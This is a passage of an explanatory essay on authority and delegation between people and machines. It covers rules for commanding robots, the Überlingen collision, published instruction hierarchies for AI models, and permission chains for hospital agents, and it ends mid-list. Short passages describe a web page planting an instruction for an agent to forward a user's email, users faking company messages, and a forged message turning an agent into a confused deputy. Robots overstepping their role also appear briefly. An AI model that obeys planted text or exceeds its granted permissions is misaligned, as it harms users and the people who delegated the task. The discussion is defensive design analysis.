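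In their catalogue of regulation, Feltovich and colleagues describe how such powers arise, which they call the constitution of authority, a phrase they take from Wohlmuth. A rule may come from legislation, a court order, an agreement, plain force or divine intervention, or it may emerge gradually from social life. People become enforcers of rules through election, ritual, testing or accreditation, and interpreters of rules through appointment, credentials or election. Feltovich and colleagues call enforcers guardians, and their examples are police officers, parents and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises publicly traded companies in the United States. Interpreters, such as judges, are necessary because it is often unclear how a rule applies to a particular case.

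The catalogue leaves its parts on guardians and interpreters largely undeveloped, and the gap matters more once machines are involved. A route-checking program is a guardian whose authority comes from whoever installed it, rather than from a test or an oath. In a hospital, it may therefore block a surgeon's request only if the person who installed it had the right to restrict surgeons. Interpretation is harder to trace. With a formal policy, much of it happens when somebody writes the definitions, while a language model with a constitution in ordinary English has to interpret the rules again at every request.

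### Seven rules for a team of robots

The KAoS group wrote rules about who may command a robot and tried them on a cluttered pier, where two people and five robots searched for an intruder. One person, the Commander, directed the search from a distance by speech and through a graphical display. The other, the Lieutenant, walked the pier with the robots. The Commander formed two teams of two robots each. A robot led one team and the Lieutenant led the other. The fifth robot, tBot, belonged to neither team.

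The first four rules set out the chain of command:

1. A robot may perform actions that its team leader requests.
2. A robot may accept actions that a higher authority requests, meaning someone directly above it in the chain of command.
3. A robot may not perform actions at the request of just anyone.
4. A robot may accept actions that it starts itself.

The other three keep the team leader informed:

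5. A robot must notify its team leader when a higher authority requests an action.
6. A robot must notify its team leader when it starts an action of its own.
7. A robot must notify its team leader when such an action finishes, whether it has completed, aborted or failed.

Rule 3 is a general ban, and the three permissions are exceptions to it, so they need a higher priority than the ban. Under default-deny, where anything not permitted is forbidden, the ban would be unnecessary.

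Suppose the Lieutenant tells one of his robots to search behind a container. Rule 1 permits this, and the group's general rules for teammates require the robot to acknowledge the request and report when it finishes. The notification rules don't apply because the leader made the request himself.

If the Commander then sends the same robot to watch the fence, Rule 2 permits it to accept and Rule 5 requires it to tell the Lieutenant, who might otherwise plan the search around a robot that has left. When the robot finishes at the fence, it reports to the Commander, who made the request, but no rule requires it to tell the Lieutenant that it is free again.

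In the demonstration, the Lieutenant tried to use tBot to catch the intruder. tBot was not on his team, so the software treated him like anyone else outside the chain of command and blocked his order. He then asked the Commander, who assigned tBot to the Lieutenant's team, and the same order went through under Rule 1. The Commander had changed who led tBot without editing any of the seven rules. However, the rules do not require a robot to report a refused request, so a stranger could try one robot after another without any team leader hearing about it.

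A robot may also start an action itself under Rule 4, such as moving to get a better view of the water. Under Rules 6 and 7, the leader receives notice when the action starts and ends, but he does not have to approve it. If he objects, he has to order the robot to stop after it has set off. That is acceptable for a slow robot crossing a pier but would be dangerous for one that could open a fuel valve.

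Read literally, the rules let a robot *accept* a request from the Commander but do not lift the ban on *performing* it. If the software treated accepting and performing as separate actions, the robot could agree to go to the fence and then be unable to move. The robots did follow the Commander during the demonstration, so the coded version presumably avoided this problem.

A larger gap is that the rules permit a robot to follow its leader's requests but do not oblige it to, so a robot that ignored the Lieutenant would break none of them. The rules also don't rank the Lieutenant and the Commander. If the Lieutenant said "search" and the Commander said "stand still", both requests would be permitted. Most soldiers would follow the Commander, but a robot needs an explicit rule to do so. The group offered the rules as a starting point, and the demonstration shows only that software can apply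 them to real robots. The group did not compare the team with one that worked without such rules.

### When a machine blocks an order

The software stopped the Lieutenant's order because the people who wrote the rules had already decided that a leader commands only his own team. This did not give tBot a higher rank than his. Similarly, when a car brakes for a pedestrian while its driver presses the accelerator, it does so because the manufacturer, and perhaps a regulator, decided that braking should take precedence in that situation. A driver who objects has a dispute with them rather than with the car. They could have decided otherwise, and they should have to answer for their decision if the car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a lorry hits it from behind.

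This explanation works best when the rule leaves little to judge. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within a metre applies a distance that somebody chose. A robot that uses a language model to refuse "hazardous" requests has to decide what is hazardous, often in cases the rule's author never imagined. It still acts on the author's authority, but the author has decided much less of the outcome. A hospital with such a robot should name a person who can review its refusals, because otherwise the model's interpretation of the hospital's rules is final.

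The power to switch a machine off is different from the power to direct it. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates a mandate from ownership. A mandate is a revocable authorization to act on behalf of someone, called the principal, who grants it. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Suppose a customer lets a software assistant that runs on a vendor's computers manage her calendar. She can revoke the mandate while the assistant keeps running. The vendor can shut the assistant down but has no right to rearrange her appointments. Ferreira assigns answerability to the principal while a mandate is in force and to the owner when there is none. The paper is theoretical, but the distinction is useful because a company that can stop an agent may wrongly assume that it also has the right to direct it.

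### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars and trucks, worked out how authority relates to three other concepts. They define the four as follows:

- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time and tools.
- Authority is what somebody or something is allowed to do.
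- Control is influencing a situation so that it develops in the way one prefers.
- Responsibility is a duty that people assign beforehand, and for which they hold someone accountable afterwards.

A driver needs ability to control a car successfully and authority to be allowed to. Neither makes her do it, but a sense of responsibility may. How she then uses her control affects how much blame she deserves if something goes wrong. The researchers add a condition for a consistent design, which applies to each party's share of the task:

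responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be held responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or given more authority than they can handle. A small child holding a parent's hand at a busy road has little ability to judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and takes the blame if it goes wrong. This limit on authority resembles the advice of Bradshaw and colleagues to match a machine's freedom to its ability.

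The framework also separates the authority to control the car from the authority to change who controls it. In normal driving with the HAVEit system, only the driver could switch between levels of automation, though the car could suggest a change. If a crash was imminent and the driver could not react in time, the car was allowed to take over. The driver could still override it, even though he no longer had the ability to handle the situation. The researchers acknowledge that this breaks the condition, but they accepted it because the liability law and regulations of the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

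Designers and regulators settle most of this before anyone gets into the car. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, later related the same concepts to accountability and meaningful human control, a prominent phrase in debates about autonomous weapons.

The clearest violation occurs when a machine does all the work but a person remains responsible for all of it. Suppose a hospital holds a night supervisor responsible for any collision its robots cause, but lets only the supplier stop them. She has to watch the robots constantly on her screen, but if one drifts towards a patient's bed, she can only telephone the supplier. The supplier's technician could stop the robot but has less reason to watch it, because he will not be blamed for a collision. Giving the supervisor a stop button would fix this only if she also had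 enough time and information to use it.

### Answering for work that someone else does

Researchers in aviation call such cases authority-responsibility mismatches. They use "authority" more narrowly, to mean the job of carrying out a task, so a mismatch occurs whenever one party does the work and another is responsible for the result. The responsible party then has to monitor the other.

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, estimated how much extra work this causes. They simulated three aircraft approaching Schiphol airport near Amsterdam, each with its own crew, and one air traffic controller. They sorted the work into eight blocks, such as controlling speed and managing the route, and defined five ways to divide the blocks between air and ground, ranging from all eight for the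 controller to all eight for the crews. Each simulated case used one of these divisions for who did the work and one for who answered for it, which gave 25 combinations. The two divisions matched in five combinations and differed in the other twenty.

The total workload of the crews and controller depended more on who was responsible for a task than on who did it. A controller who hands a task to the crews but remains responsible for it has to check how they perform it, so checking replaces the work he handed over. When one party did a task and another was responsible for it, they also had to exchange more information.

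Part of this result follows from the program's design, which created a monitoring action whenever there was a mismatch. The simulation therefore could not have shown that people in such a position fail to monitor, or that they find an easier way to do it. The simulated crews and controller also acted instantly and made no mistakes. The simulation is useful for showing, before anyone builds the system, where the extra work would fall and when it would accumulate.

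In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA, Eric Johnson considers what happens when a pilot has too much to do. The report describes 360 simulated flights with four ways of dividing the work between a pilot and the cockpit's automation. The most manual division had no mismatches between who performed a task and who was responsible for it. The most automated had three, because the automation handled the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with air traffic control while the pilot remained responsible for all of them.

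More automation did not clearly reduce the pilot's work. With no limit on how much the pilot could do at once, the most automated division of tasks required an average of 543 actions per flight and the most manual required 773, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under heavy automation, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. A mixed arrangement, in which the pilot had to fly part of the approach and watch the automation fly the rest, required the most actions, at 902.

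When the model limited the pilot's capacity, the simulated pilot dropped the monitoring that the mismatches required. The pilot then remained responsible for the automation's work without checking it. This result also depends on the designers' assumption that most monitoring has a lower priority than other work. That is plausible, because a busy pilot will probably answer a controller's call before checking a display that has been correct all day, but only observations of real pilots could confirm it. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, propose measures that researchers can apply to real operations and to realistic simulations with people, as well as to computer models.

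### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people died. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, and the air traffic centre in Zurich was controlling both. Both also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens.

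The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the instructions came in this order:

| Seconds before the collision | Controller to the Tupolev | TCAS in the Tupolev | TCAS in the Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | "traffic, traffic" | "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | descend quickly | | |
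| 36 | | "climb, climb" | "descend, descend" |
| 29 | descend quickly | | |
| 22 | | | "increase descent" |
| 8 | | "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's pilots were starting to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in the right-hand seat replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the aircraft descended faster. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended as well.

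The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted him. The Boeing's crew told Zurich control that they were descending only 13 seconds before the collision, after they had begun the descent. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

Authority was unclear inside the Tupolev's cockpit too. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor beside him. BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. The copilot twice reported the instruction to climb and noticed the contradiction, but had little standing to resolve it because he had no official function on that flight. BFU does not list any of this among the causes.

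BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also named organisational causes. The air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. The international rules on TCAS, and consequently those of national authorities, manufacturers and airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the required procedure differently because the international rules were ambiguous. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a company's website, adds that the TCAS pilots' guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority.

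The Tupolev's crew thus had conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and no clear rule about which took precedence. According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. BFU had asked for this before it finished its report. According to FlightGlobal, it recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what the controller says and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. BFU also wanted aircraft to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that they would know when their own no longer applied.

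The new order of precedence did not remove the problem completely. In June 2011 two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. By then the rule had been clear for more than seven years. One incident cannot show how often crews do this, but it does show that they may not follow a written order of precedence.

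Part of the reason may be that such a conflict narrows people's attention. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which operators came into conflict with an automated system over authority. The operators showed perseveration (they kept trying the same response although it no longer worked) and attentional tunnelling (they fixed on one thing and missed others). People may therefore need to practise using an order of precedence before they can rely on it under stress.

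### Precedence among developers, operators and users

AI models also receive instructions from several parties at once. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing instructions for the model, and the people who use the product add their requests. OpenAI calls such a company a developer, and Anthropic calls it an operator. Both have published an order of precedence for the instructions their models receive.

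The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into levels. Root rules rank highest. They come from OpenAI, and no one can override them in a conversation. System rules rank next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, as defaults that developers and users can change. Text that the model finds on a web page or in a file has no authority by default. If a software agent finds an instruction on a web page to forward its user's email, that instruction has the same standing as a stranger's order to a robot.

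Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but says this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator may restrict the model to questions about cooking, for example, but may not turn it against users. The model should still tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information if someone's life is at risk. It should also refuse Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, but should not resist a genuine instruction from Anthropic to stop.

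The difference matters when a higher party gives a bad instruction. A strict order of authority is more predictable because the higher level always wins, but it protects users only if someone at the top has written a rule for the case. A looser order lets the model protect users in cases nobody foresaw, but it leaves more to the model's interpretation. In practice, the two documents differ less than this suggests, because OpenAI's root rules also limit what developers can do to users.

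Either order depends on knowing who is speaking. The robots on the pier could look up who belonged to which team in a directory. A language model has to infer a speaker's role largely from where the text appears in its input, and a user can easily type a message claiming to come from the company. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should be suspicious of such claims. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and neither is evidence of how often the models do so.

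### Authority over autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, governs who may approve and use autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. It also does not specify exactly what level is appropriate, so officials have to interpret the phrase for each weapon.

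Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some categories are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against fast incoming attacks. Anyone who orders the use of an autonomous weapon or operates one must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

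The directive thus gives commanders responsibility and requires designs that leave them authority. Whether they can use that authority depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer supervising a missile defence battery may have the right to stop it from firing, but if she has only four seconds to recognise that the target is an airliner, she is in much the same position as the HAVEit driver who is allowed to override a car he can no longer control.

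## Delegating tasks and permissions to machines

A nurse tells a delivery robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory by four o'clock. She has given it a task and, because she did not name a route, left it to choose one. She has not given it any new permission. The robot is already allowed to use the corridors and the lift, but if the laboratory keeps robots out, neither the task nor the choice of route allows it to enter. Someone with authority over the laboratory, probably not the nurse, has to grant that permission.

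People sometimes give machines more permissions than they intend. A manager who gives a software agent her password so that it can book a meeting room also enables it to approve invoices. The opposite mistake, giving a robot an errand without the permission to finish it, is usually less dangerous, because the robot may simply wait outside a door it cannot open until someone notices.

### Relying on a robot

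Delegation can happen without a request. Suppose a nurse notices that a robot passes the linen room at three every day and that the heavy doors open for it, so she starts wheeling her trolley through behind it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. She builds the robot's action into her plan and stops opening the doors herself, but she hasn't asked for anything. Their theory also includes mild delegation, in which one party brings about the other's action without an agreement, as the nurse would if she left a full linen bin where the robot is programmed to collect any full bin. Strict delegation requires an explicit agreement, in which the robot has accepted the task and both sides know that the nurse is relying on it.

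Falcone and Castelfranchi define the agreement through beliefs and intentions, which a delivery robot may not have, but robot designers can use messages instead. Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, treat delegation as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as saying "I promise" does. *Delegation as a communicative act* likewise looks for the conditions under which such an act succeeds. If acceptance is a message, software can record it, and the nurse can check whether the robot accepted her request or she is only relying on its usual behaviour. When the hospital reroutes the robot, a nurse whose request it accepted should hear about the change, while the nurse with the trolley, who has no such agreement, will find out only when she reaches the doors.

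A robot's discretion depends on whether the delegation is closed, with every step fixed, or open, with some steps left to the robot. Leaving a task open is convenient, and it also lets the robot act on information that the person delegating the task lacks. For example, a nurse on the ward may not know that there is a queue for the goods lift, but the robot will find out when it gets there. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness is unavoidable, because even a machine that follows fixed steps has to monitor and adjust its own movements.

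An open delegation can let the robot decide whether to act at all. "Take the bins down if they need it" leaves the robot to judge whether they do. The nurse also has to decide whether to check the result herself, leave that to the robot, give it to a third party or go without a check. If she doesn't say which, she and the robot's supplier may each assume that the other is checking.

### Doing more or other than asked

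A robot that understands why a nurse wants something may be able to help her more than it would by just following her instruction. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. In the examples below, the nurse has asked for a box of gloves from store room 2.

| Level of help | What the helper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what was asked | It brings the gloves from store room 2. |
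| Overhelp | What was asked, and more | It also brings the aprons she usually needs next. |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | Store room 2 is empty, so it brings gloves from store room 5. |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the method and does more | It brings gloves from store room 5, and the aprons. |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she had not considered, instead of the task | It leaves the gloves and brings the emergency trolley, because an alarm has sounded. |

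Normally the nurse will be pleased. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such conflicts to disappear quickly, because the helper means well and the other party often expects some initiative. They identify three situations that cause real conflict. The extra action may interfere with the rest of the plan, for instance if the nurse has already sent a porter for the aprons. The nurse and the helper may disagree about the result, as when the nurse knows that the gloves in store room 5 are the wrong size. Finally, the helper may exceed its role.

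The question of role concerns permissions, and checking each action separately does not settle it. The robot may have permission to enter store room 5 and to carry gloves, but not to change where the nurse's supplies come from. If store room 5 serves intensive care and the robot takes gloves from it, staff there will find an empty shelf. A robot that proposes the change and waits for an answer avoids this problem, but the short delay is worthwhile for gloves and not for the emergency trolley. A hospital could therefore let a robot propose any change but make only certain kinds without asking.

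### Calling a play

The captain of a sports team can delegate by calling the name of a play, because the players have practised it and know what it involves. Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and others used this idea in Playbook, an interface for supervising automated vehicles. In *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue that this kind of delegation requires the supervisor and machine to share a hierarchical model of the task, so that the supervisor can delegate at any level she chooses.

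Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a play called "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft close to a target to take pictures. Its stages include launching the aircraft, flying to the target from waypoint to waypoint, and photographing it. An operator can call the whole play and let the software choose the aircraft and the route, order each stage separately, or specify every waypoint. She can also limit a play without planning it, for example by ruling out any route over a village.

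For Miller, delegation means handing over responsibility for a task together with some authority to decide how to do it and access to some resources. His everyday example is a subordinate who books a business trip. The subordinate has more autonomy if the instruction is "Get me to LAX on Monday" than if it specifies the website and the type of flight, more again if nobody has to approve the itinerary, and more still if the spending limit is $5,000 instead of $100. Early versions of Playbook varied mainly how abstract the task was. The software was free to make any plan within the operator's limits and then submitted it for approval, before or while carrying it out. Miller proposed seven levels of authority to make that part adjustable too:

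- Full: the subordinate decides and acts without reporting.
- Inform: it decides and acts, but has to report what it did.
- Override: it may proceed unless the supervisor steps in.
- Approval: it has to wait until the supervisor accepts a plan.
- Recommend: it proposes plans, and the supervisor decides which to use and who carries it out.
- Monitor: the supervisor plans and acts, and it may comment.
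- None: the supervisor has not delegated the task.

The parts of one play can have different levels of authority. An operator might want to approve the choice of aircraft but give the software full authority over the route. This is more useful than one setting for the whole machine, because the risks are rarely spread evenly over a task. Miller warns that override authority may not work if the supervisor cannot intervene in time. The supervisor is then only informed of the action, as at the "inform" level.

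Experiments on an early version of Playbook used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, participants supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. They used plays, waypoints set by hand, or both. In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although they reported slightly more work. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and whether it could go to several robots at once. The flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

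The last result is the most instructive because choosing how to delegate is itself work, and a person with eight robots may have no time for it. The experiments are more than twenty years old, and their robots had a small set of preprogrammed plays. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), in a report on supervising unmanned vehicles, still called the empirical research a small body of work. The experiments support letting people choose between plays and direct control in a fast game, but they don't show what happens when a machine invents its own plan, as agents based on language models do.

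The later thesis *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* treats Playbook as a middle course and compares it with two extremes, delegating single tasks and delegating only a goal. It addresses the risk that people may be responsible for a machine's work without enough control or information, and may trust the machine too much or too little. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, a study with the humanoid robot Pepper, how autonomous the robot seemed affected how sincere people thought it was, but had no significant effect on the other dimensions of trust. Giving a robot more initiative may therefore do little by itself to make people rely on it.

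### Permission to delegate

A vacuum cleaner that finds spilt milk in the kitchen could ask a mopping robot to deal with it. Asking is an action, so the owner can make rules about it. In Bradshaw and colleagues' scheme, the vacuum cleaner could have one rule of each type:

- It may ask the mopping robot to clean the kitchen floor (a permission).
- It may not ask any machine outside the house to do anything (a prohibition).
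- It must hand over any spill of liquid (an obligation).
- It need not do so while the owner is at home (a waiver).

Permission to do a task and permission to delegate it are independent. The vacuum cleaner may be allowed to clean the study but not to send another machine in. It may also be allowed to delegate something it is forbidden to do itself. For example, the owner might ban it from the nursery because of its noise but let it ask the quieter mopping robot to go in. This is consistent as long as the mopping robot already has the owner's permission to enter the nursery, since the vacuum cleaner then passes on only the task and not the permission.

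If the mopping robot has no such permission, the vacuum cleaner would have to pass one on, but it has none to give. Requiring that a machine grant only permissions it holds is not enough, because an owner who lets the vacuum cleaner into the study does not automatically agree that it may let others in. She has to decide separately which of its permissions it may share. This decision matters more when the receiving machine can also delegate.

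### A prescription on its way to the ward

Suppose a clinician wants tonight's dose of an antibiotic for the patient in bed 12. She asks a coordinating agent, a program that arranges such things, to get it to the ward by six o'clock. The agent orders the dose from the pharmacy and sends a delivery robot. Leaving aside where the clinician's own authority comes from, the two grants might look like this:

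| | Clinician to coordinating agent | Coordinating agent to robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read the patient's medication list, order one dose, carry one package | Carry one package |
| Places | Pharmacy, ward 4 and the route between them | Pharmacy, ward 4 and the route between them |
| Purpose | Tonight's dose for bed 12 | Tonight's dose for bed 12 |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
| May pass on | Carrying the package | Nothing |

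The coordinating agent cannot carry the package itself, so its permission to do so is useful only because it may pass that permission on to the robot. The robot gets no access to the medication list, which it does not need.

Let G₀ be everything the clinician may grant, G₁ what she grants to the agent, T₁ the part of G₁ that the agent may pass on, and G₂ what the robot receives. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The chain is sound if

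G₂ ⊆ T₁ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

Each element of these sets has to be an action with its place, purpose and time. Otherwise "carry one package" at noon and at midnight would be the same element, and the robot could exceed its grant without leaving the set. The condition covers only permissions passed down the delegation chain. The robot may also have standing permissions of its own, for example to return to its charger.

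The nesting can break in several places. The agent may shorten the request to "bring the medicines for bed 12", which reads like a harmless summary but widens the scope from one dose to everything the patient takes. The robot's software may drop the expiry by giving every errand a standard 24-hour limit. A package stuck in a queue for the lift might then reach the ward at half past seven, after the clinician has switched to another drug.

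Purpose is the hardest part to preserve. If the message contains only "one package to ward 4", the robot will still go there after the patient has moved to ward 6, because nothing in the message connects the package with the patient. Purpose can also be lost when a permission is otherwise narrow. Suppose the coordinating agent is permitted to read the medication list to arrange tonight's dose. If it uses the list to estimate how long the patient will occupy the bed, it has performed the permitted action for another reason. Software can check that a request is labelled with the right purpose, but it cannot easily check that the label is true.

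A little arithmetic shows how such losses add up. Imagine a longer chain with four hand-offs, each of which preserves all the conditions 95 per cent of the time. If the hand-offs are independent, the chance that everything survives is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each of four hand-offs passes on 95 per cent of requests intact, and errors occur independently, about one request in five would reach the last machine with something missing or changed. The main weakness of this calculation is the 95 per cent, which is an assumption; the true figure probably differs greatly between a fixed electronic form and a message in ordinary English. Independence is also doubtful, because two agents that use the same language model may misread the same phrase. This matters less than one might expect, since 95 per cent of requests would arrive intact if all the errors fell on the same requests, and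 80 per cent would if no request had more than one error.

The calculation also assumes that a lost condition is never recovered. But if the clinician's original grant is attached to the request, the robot can check its instructions against that grant instead of relying on the last message. A wrong summary along the way would then cause a refusal at the pharmacy rather than a wrong delivery on the ward.

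### Proving and narrowing a grant

To make that comparison, the robot has to verify that the grant came from the clinician. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this for software agents by extending OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets you grant an app access to your calendar. An agent would carry credentials that identify it and the person it acts for, and that specify the limits on its authority. OAuth has been in use for years, but the extension to agents is still a design. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that the proposal covers only digital agents, so it does not address what robots do to people and things. Credentials also don't show whether the agent interpreted the request correctly, so a coordinating agent with valid credentials can still order the wrong drug.

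*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a more general scheme. An agent that delegates part of its task would have to pass on only the permissions that part needs. These permissions would specify operations as well as resources, such as reading certain rows of a database without changing them. Where a mistake would be serious, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval if necessary.

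Tomašev and colleagues add meta-permissions, which are permissions about granting permissions and correspond to T₁ in the hospital chain, because an agent may be competent to use a permission but unable to judge who else can be trusted with it. An outside party might have to check any delegation such an agent proposes. They also want permissions to be cancelled down the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly falls or there is a sign of suspicious behaviour.

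Passing on fewer permissions does not help if the receiving machine also uses its own. Suppose the delivery robot may enter every ward, but the coordinating agent may send packages only to ward 4. An attacker uses a forged message to trick the agent into requesting a delivery to ward 6. If the robot checks only its own permissions, it will go, giving the attacker access to a ward that was closed to the agent. Security engineers call a machine in this position a confused deputy. To prevent this, the robot has to make the delivery only if both its own permissions and the agent's allow it.

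*Intelligent AI Delegation* presents no experiment and makes some demanding assumptions. Whoever delegates has to know in advance which permissions the task needs. That is easy for a fixed errand but hard for an open-ended one, where the permissions needed depend on the method the other agent chooses. If the grant is too narrow, the robot has to keep asking for more, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without looking. They also acknowledge that reputation may mislead, since an agent can earn a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Cancelling a permission requires a connection, so a robot that is out of radio contact will not learn that its grant has ended unless the grant has its own expiry time.

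They also address chains of delegation that nobody at the top can follow. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Since a program has no money of its own, the first option makes sense only if a company or an insurer would pay. The second is easier to put into practice. In the hospital, the coordinating agent could be allowed to send one of the hospital's own robots but required to go back to the clinician before involving an outside courier.

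### Drawing a boundary around an agent

A subset of permissions is easy to check if the actions are on a list. Software agents often face actions that nobody listed, so Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define the permitted region by conditions. They call it a delegation envelope, a region of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. With A for the available actions and ∧ for "and", the envelope D is

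D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action belongs to the envelope D if it fits the meaning of the request (σ), relies on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and has the necessary institutional authority (ι). Inside the envelope, the agent acts on its own. At the boundary, it has to ask, and outside the envelope, it has to refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

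Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It has to find a flight that arrives in time, consult the current travel policy and use airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may proceed alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. The envelope thus limits more than spending. An agent that finds a cheap flight using an outdated policy has broken the evidence condition, even if the booking turns out well.

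If the available actions stay the same, tightening any condition can only shrink the envelope. Each link in a chain can therefore safely restrict the next by adding conditions, but it can never drop one. Checking actions one by one is not enough, however. If the agent changes the booking three times and the fare rises by 150 each time, every step is within the limit, but the employer pays 450 more. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover accumulated risk or stop one party from both drafting and approving a payment.

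The formula defines which actions are inside and outside the envelope, but not the boundary where the agent has to ask. A fare increase of 199 satisfies the rule, so the agent may go ahead, although in the example it is supposed to ask about an increase close to the limit. An employer who wants the agent to ask has to write a second rule, such as one that requires it to ask about increases of 180 or more. A probabilistic version of the envelope handles uncertainty better. It requires more confidence for more serious actions, so an agent that is fairly sure of the meeting time might hold a fare but not buy the ticket. But someone has to supply trustworthy probabilities for this version. If an agent is 95 per cent sure of each of the four conditions and they are independent, it should be only 81 per cent sure that all four hold.

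Armesto and Kolb describe their work as a conceptual framework. They predict that when a request is unclear, settling its terms will help more than giving the model extra reasoning time, but they have not yet tested this.

A simpler boundary sorts actions into three groups. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) applies it to a system that prepares patients to leave hospital, in which a coordinating agent divides the work among three others. The system may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders, even if told to. If the agents disagree about a patient's medicines, the matter goes to a clinician.

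Three groups are coarser than an envelope but easier for a nurse to remember and an auditor to check. Arora and colleagues would also require a team to justify using an agent before deciding what to delegate. In their example, a proposed agent for reviewing computer code fails this test because a single call to a language model would be enough. They developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it on a working system.

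### A patient's consent

A clinician's authority to order a medicine does not mean the patient has agreed to receive it from a robot. Haklidir uses the term "consent chain degradation" to describe how consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the situation each time one robot passes a task to another. This is worse with robots than with software because a patient cannot undo swallowing a dose.

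In his design, a record of consent lists the person, the permitted actions, the places, the period and any exclusions. It also has a setting that lets the robot pass the consent on, which is off by default. That default is sensible because a patient who lets one robot help her wash has not agreed to let it choose a replacement.

Haklidir also proposes a score for the risk that consent no longer covers an action. In his example, a patient has agreed to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse robot passes the delivery of a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which leaves giving it to a bedside robot. Four quantities between 0 and 1 enter the score, with weights that he chose for illustration:

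- how hard the action is to undo (0.6, weight 0.4)
- how much of the maximum period has passed since the patient agreed (three hours out of eight, or 0.375, weight 0.2)
- the length of the chain (three out of a maximum of five, or 0.6, weight 0.2)
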